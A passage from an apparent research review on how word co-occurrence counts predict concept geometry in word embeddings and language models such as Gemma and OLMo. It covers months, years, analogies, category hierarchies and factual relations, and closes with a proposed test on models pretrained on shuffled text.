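The yearly wave, with *n* = 1, produces the circle. Karkada and colleagues found that similarity in Wikipedia text falls roughly exponentially with the time interval, and they proved that slower waves have larger amplitudes when this happens. For many evenly spaced words whose similarity falls by a factor of *e* over six months, their formula makes the twice-yearly wave about half as large as the yearly one. A plot of the two largest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and adding the third bends it into the saddle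 shape that earlier studies reported.

Years don't wrap around as months do, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. For places, similarity depends on distance in two dimensions, and the largest components vary slowly across the map.

### Tests on word embeddings and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and a window of 16 words on each side. Instead of PMI they used a closely related quantity that always stays between −2 and 2:

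M(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j) ] / ½[ P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. Like PMI, M is zero for independent words. They computed the word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, and these vectors approximate the ones word2vec learns.

The months formed a circle in the correct order. This is unlikely to be luck, because there are almost 20 million ways to arrange 12 items around a circle, ignoring rotations and mirror images. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the interval between two years no longer determines how often they co-occur.

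The researchers then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is May" and took the vector of the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a curve. The components for the 48 contiguous US states also resembled those of a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states.

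The theory roughly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. For the map of the states, the researchers chose two constants by eye, though they report that the result hardly depends on them.

The word vector for "May" falls off the circle because "may" is also a verb, as in "it may rain", so the researchers left it out when calculating the circle's dimensions. In Gemma, the bare word "May" stayed out of place through all the layers, but when the prompt mentioned the month of the year, the distortion faded in later layers. A table of pairwise counts has only one entry for "may" with each other word, so vectors derived from it can't adjust to context in this way. The adjustment doesn't require word order, though, because the word "month" is a sufficient clue anywhere in the prompt.

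### Removing the counts between months

The circle does not come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to the value for independent words and recalculated the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months (again without May) still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between their vectors were close to the original entries.

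The information comes from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. To show how this works, the four-season example can be extended with "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", which are given the same pattern of similarities to one another and to the seasons. "Ski", for example, has 1 with winter, 0.5 with spring and autumn, and 0 with summer. If all 16 entries between seasons are then set to zero, the three largest eigenvalues of the new table are 3.24, 1.62 and 1.62. When only these three dimensions are kept, the dot product of a season with itself is 0.45, that of neighbouring seasons is 0.22, and that of opposite seasons is 0. This is the original pattern at 45% of its size, recovered from a table in which every entry between seasons is zero.

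In a similar reconstruction with real counts, ten strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The full vocabulary contains far more seasonal words, and the eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow with the number of such words. The deletion changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to disturb that pattern.

Karkada and colleagues ran this test by editing the table of counts and leaving the corpus unchanged, although their abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting those sentences would also have lowered the months' counts with every other word in those sentences, which might have weakened the circle further. They ran the test only on word embeddings, so it does not show what Gemma would have learned from a corpus without such sentences.

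### Analogies and categories

Word vectors often support analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this from counts by assuming that every word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. In the simplest version, two words that agree on attribute *k* co-occur 1 + sₖ times as often as they otherwise would, and two that disagree co-occur 1 − sₖ times as often. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum:

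PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ γₖ · aₖ(i) · aₖ(j), with γₖ = ½ log[ (1 + sₖ) / (1 − sₖ) ]

where aₖ is +1 if the word has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. Apart from the constant, this is a dot product with one dimension per attribute. If the first attribute is royal and the second is male, "king" is (+1, +1), "man" is (−1, +1) and "woman" is (−1, −1). King minus man plus woman is then (+1, −1), which is "queen". Rescaling each dimension by √γₖ doesn't affect the result.

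Korchinski and colleagues tested word vectors built from Wikipedia counts on a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, including plurals and nationalities. Vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio did better than vectors built from the ratio itself, as the theory predicts. They then deleted the co-occurrence counts for the word pairs in each family, such as a noun and its plural, and accuracy barely fell. In their model, the eigenvalues that encode the analogies are of order 2ᵈ for *d* attributes, and the deletion changes them by at most about the square root of that. With eight attributes, the eigenvalues are around 256 and the change is at most about 16.

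Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies survive even after removing the sentences that contain both words of a pair from the corpus. This is a stricter test than editing a table of co-occurrence counts, but it also concerned word embeddings.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach to categories, such as the fact that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measured the distance between nouns in WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones. On Wikipedia, average co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with this distance:

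f(distance) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · distance)

In the tree that Nava and Wyart use, "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and "bird" and "tree" are four steps apart, through "organism". The formula gives a similarity of 0.166 for the first pair, 0.014 for the second, and 1.967 for a word with itself. For the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the eigenvector with the same value for every word has an eigenvalue of 2.16. The one that separates plants from animals has 2.11, and the two that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have 1.80 each. Broader distinctions therefore have larger eigenvalues. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree in which similarity falls with distance.

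For the test, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 nouns from each of 21 starting words and compared the largest dimensions of the nouns' actual vectors with those the formula predicts. The overlap was well above that for randomly reassigned vectors, both in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to turn its final state into a probability for each token. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was still above chance but much smaller.

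Unembedding vectors are the part of a language model most like word2vec vectors, because each token has the same vector in every context. Finding the pattern there is therefore less surprising than finding it in the layers where the model processes a sentence. However, the prompts for the middle layers were single words such as "Animal", and a different prompt or layer might have shown more.

Park and colleagues observed that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the vector of the general concept. They argued that this lets a model change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart challenge this explanation because they found the same near-perpendicular steps in vectors calculated from the formula alone. They conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their calculation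 supports only the weaker conclusion that usefulness isn't needed to explain the pattern, since usefulness could also shape a language model during training.

### Co-occurrence and factual relations

While the studies above compare shapes, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of times two terms occurred together in a model's training data with how the model represents the relation between them. It uses 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument.

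When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its many layers turn the vector *s* for "Miles Davis" into a vector *o* from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula approximates this whole computation for nearly every subject:

o ≈ W·s + b

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance "guitar" in place of "trumpet". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

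They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, searching the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. Average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. The score typically exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training a relation reached this level.

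These counts ignore which term came first, but they don't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of word order. A passage that contains both "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" often states that he played it, and the researchers use co-occurrence because it is a good proxy for how often the text states the fact. A high count therefore means that the model read many ordered sentences about the relation. The study also did not change the training data, so common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

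The link is also looser for individual pairs. Predictions of counts from the quality of the linear formula were within a factor of ten for 65% of the objects in GPT-J, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. For subject–object pairs in OLMo, the predictions were within that range 68% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing the average. A model can also know a relation without representing it with a linear formula. After seeing five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star in 84% of cases, but its causality score for this relation was 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

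### Proximity and direction in window counts

None of these counts match what a shuffled sentence contains. Karkada and colleagues weighted each pair by 17 minus the distance between the words, so neighbours get a weight of 16 and words 16 places apart get 1. In "my old dog bit the man last Tuesday", the pair "old dog" gets 16 and the pair "my Tuesday" gets 10. In a shuffled sentence of 20 words, any two words are seven places apart on average, so every pair has an average weight of about 10. Window counts partly keep the difference between words that are usually neighbours and words that only share a sentence, but shuffling erases it.

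However, these tables record only word pairs, while a model can learn higher-order co-occurrence from shuffled sentences. The success of pairwise window counts therefore doesn't directly confirm the claim by Sinha and colleagues that pretraining works through higher-order co-occurrence.

Proximity between words probably matters little for the geometry of month names, though it should matter more for grammar. Karkada and colleagues report that their results do not depend strongly on the window size or the weighting, and "ski" and "December" would remain in the same sentence after a shuffle.

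The counts also don't record direction. For every position in the text, the program counts the word *d* places earlier and the word *d* places later with the same weight. Reversing the entire corpus only swaps these two words, so it produces the same table of counts and the same word vectors. The vectors therefore can't encode whether "the" comes before or after its noun, or whether a corpus reports that dogs bite men or that men bite dogs. This holds for any number of dimensions and any amount of text, as long as the program counts both sides equally.

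The same is true of the circle of months. April lies between March and May, but the circle looks the same when reflected, so it doesn't show which neighbour comes later. A model that uses the circle to find the month "five months after November" also needs the direction. Other counts might supply it, since "early" may occur more often near "January" and "late" near "December", but they still wouldn't give the order of words in a text. A transformer can learn both the calendar's direction and word order from sentences in normal order.

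### Predicting, causing and exhausting a representation

Three claims each need their own evidence: that co-occurrence counts predict a representation's geometry, that they cause it, and that they account for everything the representation encodes.

There is good evidence that the theory predicts concept geometry. Using only co-occurrence counts and a few fitted constants, it gives the correct order of the months, the curve formed by the years and the sequence of distinctions in a hierarchy. It also predicts details that researchers had not set out to explain, such as the shapes formed by plotting any two dimensions of the years against each other.

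The counts certainly cause the geometry of the word embeddings, because the researchers calculated the vectors from the counts alone. It is much less certain that they cause the geometry in Gemma. Karkada and colleagues attribute the counts to a hidden variable, the time of year, which influences the words people use. The same variable also influences ordered sentences such as "May comes after April", from which a language model could learn the circle of months. The counts and the model's geometry could then match because both reflect the calendar. Testing whether the counts cause the geometry would require changing them in a corpus, keeping other sources of information as intact as possible, and training a new language model on the result. None of the four studies did this.

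Co-occurrence counts do not fully determine a language model's representations. Some of the exceptions come from tokenization. Gemma splits a year into digits, so the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another more than the counts predict. For the US states, the largest component in Gemma reflected whether a state's name has two tokens, as "West Virginia" does, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison. More important for word order, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BERT's higher layers distinguish the subject from the object in sentences with exactly the same words, which vectors derived only from order-free counts could not do.

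Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, provide evidence of another kind. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children that also describe the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the scene and one for speech, so a model had to learn that a "book" in the scene is what people call a "book". For 100 nouns, the researchers measured how much more probable the spoken word became when the scene contained the matching object instead of a different one:

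gain = log [ P(word | matching object) / P(word | other object) ]

If the match raises the probability from 1% to 5%, for example, the gain is log 5, or about 1.6. Transformers showed a positive gain. Wu and colleagues report that simple co-occurrence statistics can't fully explain it, and they trace it to middle-layer attention heads that retrieve the object from the context.

State-space models, a newer type of recurrent network, also learned the link, but one-directional LSTMs, an older type, did not. Co-occurrence counts are a property of the text, so they can't by themselves explain why only some architectures learned it. All the sentences in this experiment were in normal order, and finding the object mentioned earlier mainly requires looking up content, so the result does not show that word order matters.

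Geometry may also depend on which combinations of words appear in a model's training data. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". Each model was trained on 100,000 examples, which covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, depending on the model. A model trained on 8% of the commands arranged the basic concepts differently from one trained on 80%. If the researchers chose the commands at random, any two basic words would have occurred together about equally often in both sets, so pairwise counts would not explain the difference. Chance variation between training runs could explain it, however, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

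The models made more errors on commands whose concepts had vectors at smaller angles to one another. Lu and colleagues found the same relationship when larger language models had to combine two facts or recall a fact in another language. A complete theory that derives the angles from counts would therefore also have to predict which combinations a model gets wrong.

### The missing test on shuffled models

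Looking for the circle of months in a model pretrained on shuffled text would be the most direct way to connect this work with the shuffling experiments. No one appears to have published such a test for months, years, places or categories. *Word Order and World Knowledge* comes closest. It tested analogies and found only slight differences between RoBERTa models pretrained on shuffled and natural text. This result fits the theory of Korchinski and colleagues, which does not depend on word order, but analogies are only one of the patterns in question.

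The models released by Sinha and colleagues could be used to test whether co-occurrence produces the circle in a transformer. If it does, the model pretrained on word-shuffled sentences should have one, because shuffling leaves "ski" and "December" in the same sentence. The model trained on text shuffled within 512-token blocks should have a similar, perhaps noisier, circle, since words from the same passage stay together. The unigram model, which was trained on random words, should have none.

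The natural-order model would have to be tested first, to establish that a RoBERTa of this size forms a circle at all. A prompt in normal word order, such as "The month of the year is May", would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on scrambled sentences, so a missing circle might reflect the prompt instead of what the model learned. Comparing the models' input embeddings, which don't depend on a prompt, would avoid this problem, and averaging over many scrambled prompts would reduce it. If the word-shuffled model's circle were as clear as the natural-order model's, this would be the first evidence that co-occurrence within sentences is enough to produce the geometry in a transformer.
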